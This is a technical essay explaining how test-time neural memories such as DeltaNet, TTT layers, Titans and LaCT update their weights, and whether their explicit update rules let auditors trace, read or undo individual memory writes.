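# Can Explicit Update Rules Make Test-Time Neural Memory Auditable?

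## How a memory that is trained while it reads works

Some language models have a test-time neural memory, a matrix or small neural network that stores what the model keeps of the text so far. Its weights keep changing while the model processes a text, whereas ordinary network weights stop changing when training ends. For each new token (a word or piece of a word), the memory takes a step of gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, on a small loss function that its designers wrote into the architecture. The main families of these memories are delta-rule layers such as DeltaNet, test-time training (TTT) layers, and Titans, an architecture from Google Research.

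The loss and the update fit in a line or two of mathematics, so one might hope to audit such a memory by checking what each write stored, which token it came from, and how it affected the output. Most of what happens inside a neural network can't be checked this way. How well such an audit would work depends on the details of how the memory works.

### Why the memory has a fixed size

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. In the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, attention layers provide access to those earlier tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors, called the key, the value and the query. The layer adds the key and the value to a list. It then compares the current query with every key on the list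 and returns a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on values whose keys resemble the query. Because every past token keeps its own entry, the list grows with the text, and the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

Recurrent layers instead carry a state of fixed size from token to token. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, describe both kinds of layer with the same three parts: an initial state, an update rule and an output rule. Attention's update rule appends to the state. A recurrent layer's update rule has to compress, because a text of 100,000 tokens must fit in the same storage as a text of 100. To decide what the rule should keep, Sun and colleagues start from the observation that ordinary training already compresses a very large body of text into a fixed number of weights. So they make the state a small model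 and update it by training that model on the text as it arrives.

### Two sets of weights, two loops

The network now has weights of two kinds. The fast weights are those of the memory state, and they change during reading. The slow weights are everything else, and they stay fixed once ordinary training is over. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, reduce the work of the memory to two operations, update and apply. For a single token it goes like this:

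1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by slow matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q. Usually it computes a learning rate η from the token as well.
2. It runs the memory f on the key, compares the answer with the value under the inner loss L, and moves the fast weights W one gradient step: W ← W − η ∇L(f(k), v). This is the write.
3. It runs the updated memory on the query and passes the answer, f(q), to the rest of the network. This is the read, and it changes nothing in the memory.

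The sequence of writes is the inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets the slow weights. It runs the inner loop on training texts, measures the next-token prediction error, and backpropagates that error through all the inner updates, which requires taking gradients of gradients. This tunes the slow weights so that the inner loop produces a useful memory whenever it runs. The matrices that produce keys and values stay constant during the inner loop.

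The inner updates run both during training and when the model is in use. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) resets the fast weights to a learned starting point between sequences, which is the usual arrangement. Each memory state therefore belongs to one text or conversation, and the model does not acquire permanent knowledge this way.

The inner loss measures whether the memory returns v when it gets k. It doesn't directly measure next-token prediction. The outer loop determines what k and v stand for, so no designer decides, for example, that a key should encode a person's name and the value her profession. Sun and colleagues describe the outer loop as selecting one task from a family of possible ones, with next-token prediction as the criterion. In the early layers of a 125-million-parameter network, they found that a single gradient step lowered the inner loss on the current token,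 though not to zero, and that the improvement over the starting weights grew as the text went on.

### The additive write and the delta rule

The simplest memory is a single matrix W, which returns the product Wk when given a key k. The inner loss determines how a write changes W, and most methods in the field use one of two losses.

Take first a loss that rewards the memory for giving an answer aligned with the value, the negative dot product L = −vᵀWk. Its derivative with respect to the entry of W in row i and column j is −vᵢkⱼ, so the whole gradient is the matrix −vkᵀ (an outer product, in which every entry of v multiplies every entry of k). A gradient step subtracts η times the gradient:

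W ← W + η v kᵀ

This is the additive write. It adds the new value to whatever the matrix already returns for k, and the change does not depend on the memory's old content. A memory that receives the same pair twice therefore stores it at double strength. The loss has no minimum, since a larger W can always lower it.

Now take the squared error instead, L = ½‖Wk − v‖². The gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ, and the step becomes:

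W ← W + η (v − Wk) kᵀ

This is the delta rule. The quantity v − Wk is the residual, the value minus what the memory already returns for that key. A memory that already returns v has a residual of zero and does not change at all. (Some papers leave out the factor ½. That doubles the gradient and amounts to a different η.)

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, set out this correspondence between losses and writes for a range of published layers. The additive write, read out with a query, is exactly linear attention, where the output is the query multiplied by a running sum of key-value products. The recurrent layer Mamba-2 uses the same write, with a decay on the old state. The write also depends on where the layer computes the gradient. Sun and colleagues prove that a linear memory with the squared-error loss also reduces to linear attention if the memory starts at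 zero and the layer computes every gradient at that starting point. At W = 0 the residual is just v, so the update becomes the additive write.

### Two tokens, worked through

Suppose the memory starts empty (W = 0) and η = 1. The first token has key k₁ = (1, 0) and value v₁ = (1, 0). The second has key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and value v₂ = (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, so they are not perpendicular.

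The first write comes out the same under both rules, because an empty memory returns zero and the residual equals the value. With matrices written row by row,

W = v₁k₁ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

This correctly returns (1, 0) for k₁, but it also returns (0.6, 0) for k₂, where the layer has not yet written anything.

At the second token the rules part ways. The additive write adds v₂k₂ᵀ = [[0, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], which gives

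W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]]

The delta rule first subtracts what is already there. The residual is (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1), its outer product with k₂ is [[−0.36, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]], and adding that to the old matrix gives

W = [[0.64, −0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

Reading both memories with both keys:

| Query | Value written at this key | Additive write returns | Delta rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
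| k₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
| k₂ | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |

The errors in the table come from interference between the two keys, whose dot product is 0.6. Under additive writing, each read returns its own value plus 0.6 times the other one. Under the delta rule, the read at the newer key returns its value exactly, but the read at the older key, k₁, is off by about 0.70 (the length of the error vector), against 0.60 under additive writing. Summed over both keys, the delta rule still has the smaller squared error, 0.49 against 0.72. The delta rule corrects the read at the key it is writing to, but that correction also changes the read at every other key that overlaps with it.

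How much leaks depends on the angle between the keys. If the keys were perpendicular, nothing would leak under either rule and the two matrices would be identical. If the second key were equal to the first, the delta rule would replace v₁ with v₂, while the additive memory would return their sum, (1, 1). With a learning rate of η = 0.5 at the second token, the delta rule would return (0.3, 0.5) for k₂, halfway between the old answer and the new value. For this reason, papers often call η the write strength and write it as β.

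The matrix was large enough for both pairs, since [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]] returns both values exactly. The delta rule misses this solution because it takes one step on the current pair and has no list of earlier keys to check the result against. Yang and colleagues mention an alternative, the Mesa layer, which minimizes the error over the whole history. Size does become a limit with longer texts, because a space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular keys. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that a linear memory with more than d associations must make retrieval errors.

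Something like this seems to happen in trained models. Yang and colleagues trained several 1.3-billion-parameter models and hid a single key-value pair in a long text for the model to retrieve. When the surrounding text was repetitive filler, which gave the model little to store, DeltaNet retrieved the item 98.8% of the time at 8,000 tokens. When the text consisted of real essays, it retrieved the item 18.6% of the time at 4,000 tokens. A version with a learned forget gate, which can shrink the whole state before a write, reached 92.2% on that second test. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to collisions between stored items. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure how much the keys overlapped, but the scores follow the pattern we would expect from the arithmetic.

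### Where the idea comes from, and the main designs

Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960. Learned fast-weight programming dates from the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber built systems in which a slow network learned to change the weights of a fast one. One kind of update was the outer product of two vectors that the slow network generated. Older associative memories, such as Hopfield networks, used hand-designed rules to link patterns supplied to them. In 2021 Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention uses the same outer-product update, apart from normalization. They replaced its additive write with a delta rule that has a learned write strength, producing the layer now known as DeltaNet. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review, treats many recent layers, including Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, as fast-weight programmers that differ in their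 update rules.

Sun and colleagues (2024) generalized the construction by letting the memory be any model. They tried a linear model (TTT-Linear) and a two-layer network (TTT-MLP, where MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network). *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) kept the squared-error loss and added momentum and forgetting to the optimizer. LaCT, by Zhang and colleagues, returns to a dot-product loss.

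| Design | Memory state | Inner loss | Inner optimizer | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | matrix | squared error | one gradient step per token, learned rate | Schlag and colleagues |
| Gated DeltaNet | matrix | squared error | the same, after a learned decay of the state | Yang and colleagues |
| TTT-Linear | matrix, with normalization and a skip connection | squared error | gradient descent in blocks of 16 tokens, learned rate | Sun and colleagues |
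| TTT-MLP | two-layer network, with the same additions | squared error | as for TTT-Linear | Sun and colleagues |
| Titans | network of one or more layers | squared error | gradient descent with momentum and forgetting | Behrouz and colleagues |
| LaCT | gated network of three matrices | negative dot product | one step per chunk of 2,048 tokens or more, by gradient descent or the Muon optimizer | Zhang and colleagues |

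The case for a deeper memory is expressiveness. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a matrix can only fit a linear relation between keys and values, and that a long text is unlikely to oblige. Depth has a cost for anyone who wants to follow the writes, however. Suppose the memory is a network that first turns a key into features h(k) and then multiplies them by a final matrix A. The squared-error loss still gives A a delta-rule write, with h(k) in the place of k:

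A ← A + η (v − A h(k)) h(k)ᵀ

With the dot-product loss of LaCT, A gets an additive write of the same shape. But the earlier layers of the memory also take gradient steps, so the features change. The same key produces a different h(k) a hundred tokens later, and the address under which the memory stored something has shifted. This can't happen in a memory that is a single matrix. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) builds a faster training algorithm on this split between the last layer and the earlier ones. It treats the last layer as an exact Gated DeltaNet and estimates the changing features in repeated passes. At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, its models predicted text better and recalled more from it than Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, so the added depth does help.

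### Which of these designs are in use

From the designs in the table, developers of large released models have adopted the matrix with a delta rule, nearly always alongside ordinary attention. Qwen3.5, a model family from Alibaba, is typical. According to Qwen's model cards, the 9-billion-parameter version has 32 layers in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, and the largest version, with 397 billion parameters, repeats the same group fifteen times.

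According to the 9-billion-parameter model's card, each Gated DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) of dimension 128. Each layer's memory is therefore 32 matrices of 128 by 128, or about half a million numbers, however long the text. Each matrix has room for at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. A text of a few pages produces many times that number of keys, so keys in these memories normally overlap.

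Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, is the largest example. According to the company's announcement, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and is built on Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of the company's earlier Kimi Linear. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scores close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks, though with clear gaps in mathematics and cybersecurity. Moonshot has published the weights, which matters a lot for auditing because anyone with enough hardware can run the model and record every write.

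Releases have continued through the autumn. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro (4 November 2026) with 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 attention layers. A 560-billion-parameter extension of Ling 3.0 Flash, released in October, has a higher ratio, 63 to 9. Nous Research's fine-tune of Qwen3.8-27B, released on 6 November, keeps the three-to-one ratio. The newest release seems to be Olmicro, a set of small open hybrid models from the Allen Institute for AI. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) lists it under Gated DeltaNet and dates it to 1 December.

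Only a minority of models use this design so far. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 101 entries in the gallery, the latest from around the end of August 2026, and puts 15 in the row for DeltaNet, Kimi Delta and Lightning layers. Lightning attention uses an additive write with a fixed decay rather than a delta-rule update, so the number of delta-rule models may be lower than 15. Several large models from this autumn, such as GLM-5.4 and Mistral's trillion-parameter model, have no recurrent memory layers. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reports that one team found linear attention worked fine on regular prompts but poorly in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

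Designers often add attention layers for a similar reason. On a set of real-world retrieval tasks, the purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet of Yang and colleagues averaged 30.6% and a comparable Transformer averaged 37.0%. The two hybrids, which add attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, averaged 39.0% and 40.1%. For an auditor, this means that in nearly every released model, information about an earlier token can also reach the output through attention, bypassing the memory state.

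The deeper memories are, so far, research designs, and Raschka's count has no row for TTT layers or Titans. Sun and colleagues tested TTT layers at 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Behrouz and colleagues reported Titans at 170 to 760 million. Zhang and colleagues tested LaCT on language models of up to 3 billion parameters and fitted it into a video model of 14 billion. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild Titans from the original paper, because that paper came without code and left several design choices open. Measurements on a rebuilt Titans therefore depend partly on the choices its builders made.

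## What it would mean to audit a memory write

An auditor can record every memory write that an open model such as Kimi K3 makes. What she can learn from these records depends on the kind of rule that produced the writes and on what she wants to know.

### What makes an update rule explicit

An update rule is explicit if it meets two conditions. First, the architecture fixes the form of the write: the inner loss, the optimizer, and the roles of key and value. Second, anyone who has logged the inputs to a write can compute the write from them. For the delta rule, these inputs are the old matrix W, the key k, the value v and the write strength η, and the write is η(v − Wk)kᵀ. Training affects only the numbers that go into this formula.

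The log can be small. A delta-rule write to a matrix of 128 by 128 depends on one key, one value and one or two gates, about 260 numbers in place of 16,384, and the auditor can rebuild W at any point by replaying the log from the starting state. Other designs need more. In the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues keep a second quantity S, a running total of past gradients, and update it together with the memory:

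S ← μS − η∇L
W ← (1 − α)W + S

The gates μ, η and α depend on the current token, and α sets how much the memory forgets. Two memories with the same W but different S will change differently on the same token, so the log has to cover S as well. According to *Universal Test-Time Training*, LaCT's recurrent implementation likewise carries weight matrices, optimizer accumulators and, where used, momentum buffers.

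The second condition alone would admit nearly every recurrent network. In the simple one that Sun and colleagues use for comparison, the state vector s changes by s ← σ(As + Bx), where x is the new token, A and B are learned matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Older gated networks, such as the long short-term memory of 1997, add learned gates that control what enters the state and how much of it the rest of the network receives. Anyone can compute these updates too, but their formulas have no separate variables for an address or a target, so whether a change to s stores a street name or counts brackets depends entirely on the learned matrices. The gates in DeltaNet's successors are also learned, but they scale a write whose form is fixed.

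An attention layer's update rule appends each token's key and value to a cache, so an auditor can look up any token's entry. Auditing becomes difficult when thousands of tokens share one matrix.

*Memory for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, uses "explicit" in a different sense, for a memory that has its own interface for storage and retrieval, independent of the model's ordinary computation. The survey classes Titans as explicit, and Gated DeltaNet and the attention cache as implicit, although Titans and Gated DeltaNet both have explicit update rules under the two conditions above. *GradMem* (2026) is closer to the sense used here. It contrasts its own write, which takes gradient steps on a stated reconstruction loss, with a learned rule that computes the new memory in a single forward pass.

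A network can also learn an update rule that nobody wrote. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained Transformers to predict sequences from simulated dynamical systems. They found evidence that the trained layers performed something like gradient descent on a small predictive model of the current sequence. That model existed only in the network's activations, and the network's ordinary weights stayed fixed while it processed the sequence.

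The researchers had to infer the update rule from the trained networks. They first proved that a layer of linear attention could take one gradient step if its weights had the right values, then checked whether training produced such weights. In single-layer networks, the match was nearly exact. For deeper linear networks, they found an expression that reproduced the trained model almost without loss, using 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200, but they could not easily interpret it as the algorithm they had in mind. They therefore used linear probes (simple readouts trained on a network's internal activations) to look for signs that predictions improved from layer to layer, as gradual optimization would imply. DeltaNet, they note, is "hardwired" to take one gradient step per token, so an auditor can start with its update formula already known.

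### A corrected address

Suppose a user tells an assistant early in a long conversation that she lives at 14 Alder Street. Three thousand tokens later, she corrects the address to 9 Quay Road. At the end, the assistant fills in a delivery form, and an auditor wants to know what the memory did with the two addresses.

For simplicity, this example assumes that one matrix stores each address in one write and that nothing else interferes. (A real model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, has 24 memory layers with 32 matrices each, so it makes 768 writes per token, and an address takes several tokens.) The first write leaves W = v₁k₁ᵀ. The correction has a similar key, k₂. Both keys have length 1, their dot product is 0.9, and the write strength is 0.8.

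*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) describes a delta-rule write as replacing the old value at a key with a mixture of old and new. Here the memory returns 0.9v₁ for k₂, so the residual is v₂ − 0.9v₁ and the write is 0.8(v₂ − 0.9v₁)k₂ᵀ. After the write, a query equal to k₂ returns 0.18v₁ + 0.80v₂, and a query equal to k₁ returns 0.35v₁ + 0.72v₂. Quay Road has mostly replaced Alder Street, but some of the old address remains, and how much a later query returns depends on which key the query resembles.

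"Auditing" the correction could now mean at least five things.

The least demanding audit is to recompute the write. The auditor puts the logged key, value, write strength and old matrix into the published update rule and compares the result with the change the running model made. A match confirms that the layer followed the rule at this token, but it is not evidence that the write had anything to do with an address.

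She may want to measure the write's size. With a key of length 1, the size of the overall change to the matrix is the write strength times the length of the residual, so she can rank all the writes in the conversation and see whether the correction stands out. A write can shrink a lot after it is made. If a forget gate shrinks the state by 0.1% per token, only about 5% of the first write is left when the correction arrives, even without interference from other writes.

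If the assistant puts the wrong address on the form, she will want to identify the source token. The log records the position of each write, so in a layer that writes once per token, it is easy to find the token behind a given write. It is much harder to find the source of a given part of the final matrix, or of a word on the form, because many writes contributed to each. In some designs, even a single write has more than one source. LaCT combines the contributions of at least 2,048 tokens in each write, and GradMem performs one write operation, in one or more gradient steps, for a whole context. In one version of Titans, the memory receives the output of an attention layer instead of the raw token, so a write at the word "Quay" can include information from the words around it.

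To read the content, the auditor has to translate v₂ into something like "the user lives at 9 Quay Road". v₂ is a list of numbers whose meaning the outer loop determined. Without a translation, she can't tell whether the write stored the street, the house number or only the fact that the user corrected something. She also needs to know whether the assistant used what the memory stored, since the address on the form may have come through an attention layer instead.

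Finally, if the user asks the company to remove the old address, the auditor has to undo a write. Subtracting the logged first write, v₁k₁ᵀ, from the final matrix removes too much, because the correction had already taken out most of the old address. A query equal to k₂ then returns 0.80v₂ − 0.72v₁, which contains a negative copy of the old address. Replaying the correction from a matrix that never held Alder Street gives the right answer, 0.80v₂, but repairs only that matrix. Higher layers computed their own keys and values from outputs that already reflected the old address, so a complete undo requires running the model again on an edited text. This can be done with any model, whether or not its update rule is explicit.

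Current designs don't offer all five. Zhoubian and colleagues list update rules that are "diagnosable, reversible when necessary" as a goal for future research, and they consider determining which component of a model stores what an open problem.

### The argument for auditability

The case for expecting success, as reconstructed here, has six premises. Researchers have stated parts of it, mostly while designing or explaining architectures, but the whole argument should not be attributed to any of them.

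1. The published rule is the rule that runs.
2. The inner loss shows what a write is for.
3. The surprise signal shows how much the layer writes, and why.
4. An auditor can divide the final state among the writes.
5. An auditor can read a write's content, and the model uses that content.
6. The designer, not training, fixed the rule.

Therefore an auditor can establish what each write stored, why, from which token and with what effect.

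Much published work supports the first premise. In *It's All Connected*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) give the write operation of 19 models, most in a single line. Their framework, MIRAS, describes a memory by four choices: its structure, its inner loss, its optimizer and its retention gate, which controls forgetting. They warn that these choices don't fully identify a model, because details such as extra convolutions also matter. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) likewise recommends inspecting an implementation before interpreting its inner loop.

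The second premise is close to how the designers describe their work. In the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues say they want to store the past as pairs of keys and values, and they choose the squared-error loss to do so. Wang and colleagues extend this account to a wide range of layers, including ordinary attention. They describe a layer as first memorizing, by fitting a function from keys to values, and then retrieving, by applying that function to a query. If the fit is perfect, every key returns exactly its own value. The purpose of the write at the user's correction would then be to make the memory return the new address in response to a later query about where she lives.

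Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) state the third premise unusually directly in *Titans + MIRAS*, a post on Google's research blog. They compare the gradient to a signal meaning "This is unexpected and important!" In their example, if the memory already predicts an animal word, "cat" produces little surprise and the model can skip storing it. A picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report produces a lot of surprise, so the memory should give it priority. Sun and colleagues say more soberly that their memory retains the inputs that produce large gradients. A corrected address looks like a good candidate for storage, since it conflicts with what the memory returns.

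The fourth premise starts from an identity that Sun and colleagues use to explain how to compute many updates in parallel. Under plain gradient descent, the current weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps so far. An auditor who has logged every step therefore has a list of changes that, added to the starting weights, give the final state, apart from rounding. With a forget gate, she also has to scale each step by the decay that followed it. The identity doesn't show whether each change depends only on its own token. In the address example it did not, because the correction's write contained a negative copy of Alder Street.

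The way these memories work gives the fifth premise some support. Reading leaves the memory unchanged, so the auditor can send it any query and compare the output with the logged value. This gives her the content as a vector, but she needs further evidence to put it into words and to show that the rest of the network relied on it.

As for the sixth, "hardwired" is a fair description of the delta rule, though the outer loop still learns what the rule operates on. Sun and colleagues chose to have the inner task learned this way rather than design it by hand. A designer can give up more control by letting the model learn its own update algorithm, as the sequence model in *Nested Learning* does (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025).

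The same project comes closest to a general claim of transparency. The conference abstract of *Nested Learning* describes the framework as having a "mathematically white-box nature", where "white-box" means that one can inspect a system's internal workings. The abstract of the longer version omits the phrase, but a figure caption still describes the framework as transparently representing all the inner gradient flows. Both remarks are about representing a whole model as nested optimization problems, not about whether anyone can read a particular write.

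### What a known rule gives an auditor to check

A formula alone probably doesn't make a memory write auditable. Anyone with the code can see the arithmetic of a neural network, yet Transformers are still hard to understand, even though attention has a short public formula. An explicit update rule may still help because it also assigns a role to each quantity, and those roles lead to predictions that can fail.

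Suppose a user repeats a new address word for word. If the key and value are the same as before, and the memory already returns that value, the write should be zero under the delta rule. The auditor can test this on a running model, and if she sees a large write, she knows something in her account is wrong. Perhaps the key changed with the context, or the code doesn't match the paper. If she had only inferred the update rule from behavior, she might just as easily conclude that she had the wrong rule.

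The inner loss also measures how well each write succeeded. She can compare the memory's error at k₂ before and after the correction to see how far the layer met its stated objective. She can also compute exactly what the matrix would have become with a different value or a weaker gate, holding that layer's other inputs fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues had to build and test a hypothesis about the learning algorithm before they could ask such questions, and they did so on synthetic tasks with known structure.

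The premises can also fail separately, and the five kinds of audit depend on different ones. Recomputing a write and measuring its size need only the first premise, although explaining the size needs the third. Naming the source of something in the final state needs the fourth. Reading a write as a stored address needs the second and fifth. Undoing a write needs a stronger form of the fourth, because the auditor has to know how each write changed later ones. The sixth matters most when she wants to apply a conclusion about one trained model to another. If training can change the rule, she has to establish it again for every model, and perhaps for every conversation.

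## Whether the published update rule is the rule that runs

To recompute the write that corrected the user's address, an auditor needs the rule the model actually applied. Papers usually introduce the method with the gradient step W ← W − η∇L, but designers usually add operations to make the memory faster or more stable, and each one changes the write.

| Operation | Where it occurs | What it does to the write |
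|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm inside the loss | TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | the loss compares a rescaled answer with the target |
| Target v − k in place of v | TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | the memory fits the difference between value and key |
| Learned step size | nearly all designs | the same residual produces a larger write at some tokens than at others |
| Gradients at the chunk's starting state | TTT layers, Titans, LaCT | the residual ignores earlier writes in the same chunk |
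| Weight normalization | LaCT | each write also rescales the old content |
| Orthogonalization | LaCT with Muon | strong and weak parts of a write come out about equally large |

The second row follows from a skip connection in TTT layers. The memory returns the key plus a normalized output, f(k) = k + LN(z), where z is the raw output of the matrix or small network. The error f(k) − v is therefore LN(z) − (v − k).

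These additions substantially reduce perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction error. Sun and colleagues added them one by one to a 125-million-parameter model equivalent to linear attention. LayerNorm and the skip connection lowered perplexity from 15.27 to 14.05. Computing gradients in chunks of 16 tokens, instead of computing all 2,048 at the starting state, lowered it to 12.35, and a learned step size lowered it to 11.99. TTT-Linear would be the same as DeltaNet, which uses the plain delta rule, only if it had chunks of one token and no LayerNorm or skip connection, so an auditor who applies that rule to TTT-Linear is auditing a different layer.

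### Gradients from an out-of-date memory

The textbook rule computes each gradient at the memory state left by the previous token, so it must process tokens one at a time. TTT layers, Titans and LaCT save time by computing every gradient in a chunk at the memory's state at the start of the chunk. In the Titans paper, Behrouz and colleagues define the memory with gradients taken at the previous token's state, but their equations for parallel training use the chunk's starting state.

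Suppose the user corrects her address within a few words, so both writes fall in one chunk. Suppose also that the matrix is empty when the chunk starts and the loss is plain squared error. With the same keys and write strengths as before, a query equal to k₂ now returns 0.90v₁ + 0.80v₂ instead of 0.18v₁ + 0.80v₂. The old address is slightly stronger than the new one because the delta rule behaves like an additive write within a chunk.

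Chunking also changes how repeated writes add up. If sixteen tokens write the same value at the same unit-length key with η = 0.02, the token-by-token rule leaves 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the old content. In a single chunk, each write subtracts 2% of the original amount, which leaves 68%. That difference is small, but at η = 0.2 the token-by-token rule leaves 3%, while the chunked rule overshoots and leaves more than twice the old content with its sign reversed.

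*Modular TTT* (2026) proves that, for a linear memory, the bound on a chunk's write grows in proportion to the chunk's length in tokens. To control this, an implementation can divide the gradients by the chunk length or start training with a small learned rate. Both keep the first writes small, but training can later raise the learned rate, while the division stays fixed. If the code divides by a chunk length of 256 and the auditor doesn't, her recomputed write will be 256 times too large.

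In *TNT*, Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) found that a 550-million-parameter Titans model trained with chunks of 64 tokens predicted text best when it also ran with chunks of 64, even though smaller chunks are closer to the textbook rule. The slow weights had apparently adapted to the 64-token approximation, so chunk size is part of the rule.

A model can apply two versions of its rule in the same conversation. ParaTTT estimates the memory's changes in a few repeated passes when it processes a prompt, but applies the exact token-by-token update when it generates text. Loo and colleagues ran the exact update over whole documents of about 4,000 tokens. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 5.1% higher than with the approximation, which the model also uses in training, and the two methods gave the same most likely next token at only 89.5% of positions. When the model processed 16,000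 tokens as a prompt and the next 16,000 with the exact update, perplexity on the second half rose by 10.4%. Varying the number of passes during training reduced the two increases to 1.1% and 1.7%. An auditor has to know whether an address came from the prompt or from the model's own output to tell which version of the rule the model applied to it.

Gated DeltaNet avoids this problem because its update is linear in the memory state, so its code can process a chunk in parallel and get the same result as processing it token by token. Loo and colleagues found that the two methods, run in a 16-bit number format, agreed on the most likely next token at 99.0 to 99.3% of positions. Both methods compute the same function, so the remaining disagreements are probably due to rounding. Chunking is therefore no reason to doubt that released models such as Qwen3.5 run the published rule.

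### Normalized and orthogonalized writes

LaCT does more to the gradient before it reaches the memory. In the version with the Muon optimizer, Zhang and colleagues give the write for a whole chunk as:

M ← βM + Σ ηᵢ∇Lᵢ
W ← normalize(W − Muon(M))

M is a running total of gradients, so a write also depends on earlier chunks. Muon then orthogonalizes this total. A matrix is a sum of patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with some strength (its singular value). Muon keeps the patterns but sets all the strengths to roughly 1 by dividing the matrix by its overall size and then applying a fixed polynomial five times.

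In a simple example, a linear memory with no earlier momentum receives a chunk of two tokens. Their keys are perpendicular, their values are perpendicular, and all have length 1. The layer gives the first token a step size of 1 and the second a step size of 0.1. With the constants that Zhang and colleagues use, Muon turns these strengths into about 0.70 and 0.71, nearly eliminating the tenfold difference. Zhang and colleagues note that with Muon the learned rates reflect only the relative importance of tokens within a chunk, but in this example even that information is almost entirely lost. Real chunks have thousands of tokens that share a limited number of patterns, so relative step sizes still influence which patterns the write contains.

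Weight normalization then changes what the memory already held. It rescales each weight vector to its length before the write, a detail given in Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode but not in the equation. If a write adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5 to a weight vector of length 1, rescaling shrinks the old content by about 11%, so LaCT forgets even though it has no explicit forget gate. The pseudocode also has three step sizes per token, one for each of the memory's matrices, while the equation has one.

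*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) shows that with momentum and decay alone, the state at the end of a chunk is still a weighted sum of the old weights, the old momentum and the individual tokens' gradients. Muon acts on the total, so the write is no longer a simple weighted sum, which will matter for tracing content back to single tokens.

Details like these also vary within a family of models. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes the Muon step in LaCT as optional. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, the language models use momentum, Muon and normalization, while the models that generate new views of a scene leave out momentum and Muon. The main equation uses "Update" for both cases. All layers in that architecture can also write to one shared memory, and if they do, a log from one layer isn't enough to compute the write.

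### What LayerNorm does to the delta rule

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, by Yuhe Hu of Duke University, examines the first row of the table in detail, using the released code and weights of TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP. The plain delta rule removes old content by subtracting the memory's own prediction, but LayerNorm changes this.

LayerNorm shifts the entries of a vector to have mean zero and scales them to have variance one. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β. For a raw answer z with d entries, the loss is:

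ẑ = (z − μ)/s
y = γ⊙ẑ + β
L = ½‖y − (v − k)‖²

Here μ is the mean of the entries of z, s² is their variance plus a tiny constant ε = 10⁻⁶, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gradient with respect to z takes three steps:

1. The derivative of L with respect to y is the error y − (v − k).
2. Going back through the gain multiplies this by γ.
3. Going back through the normalization applies the matrix P = I − 11ᵀ/d − ẑẑᵀ/d and divides by s, where 1 is a vector of ones.

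The matrix P removes two components from a vector: the part that is equal in every entry and the part that points along ẑ. This makes sense, because adding a constant to z or stretching it leaves ẑ the same (apart from ε), so the loss has no slope in those directions. Substituting y = γ⊙ẑ + β splits the gradient in two:

g = (1/s) P[γ²⊙ẑ + γ⊙β] − (1/s) P[γ⊙(v − k)]

The first term is the prediction part and the second is the target part. In TTT-Linear, a token contributes −η g kᵀ to the write. TTT-MLP also backpropagates g through its hidden layer.

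When outer-loop training begins, every gain is 1 and every offset is 0, so the prediction part is Pẑ/s. P removes almost everything that points along ẑ, leaving exactly (ε/s³)ẑ, which is about a millionth of ẑ when s is near 1 (it can be larger if the entries of z barely vary). In other words, LayerNorm has fixed the length of the answer, so the memory can't reduce its error by shrinking what it returns. Apart from a constant, the squared error is now a negative dot product between the normalized answer and the target.

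The target part also depends on the memory state, through ẑ and s, so TTT-Linear is not an additive memory even at the start. Suppose v − k = (1, 0, 0, 0) and all gains are 1. If the normalized answer is (1, −1, 1, −1), the target part pushes z in the direction (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). If it is (1, 1, −1, −1), the direction is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). Doubling the raw answer doubles s and halves the push. The same key and value can therefore produce different writes in different memory states, which never happens with a plain additive write.

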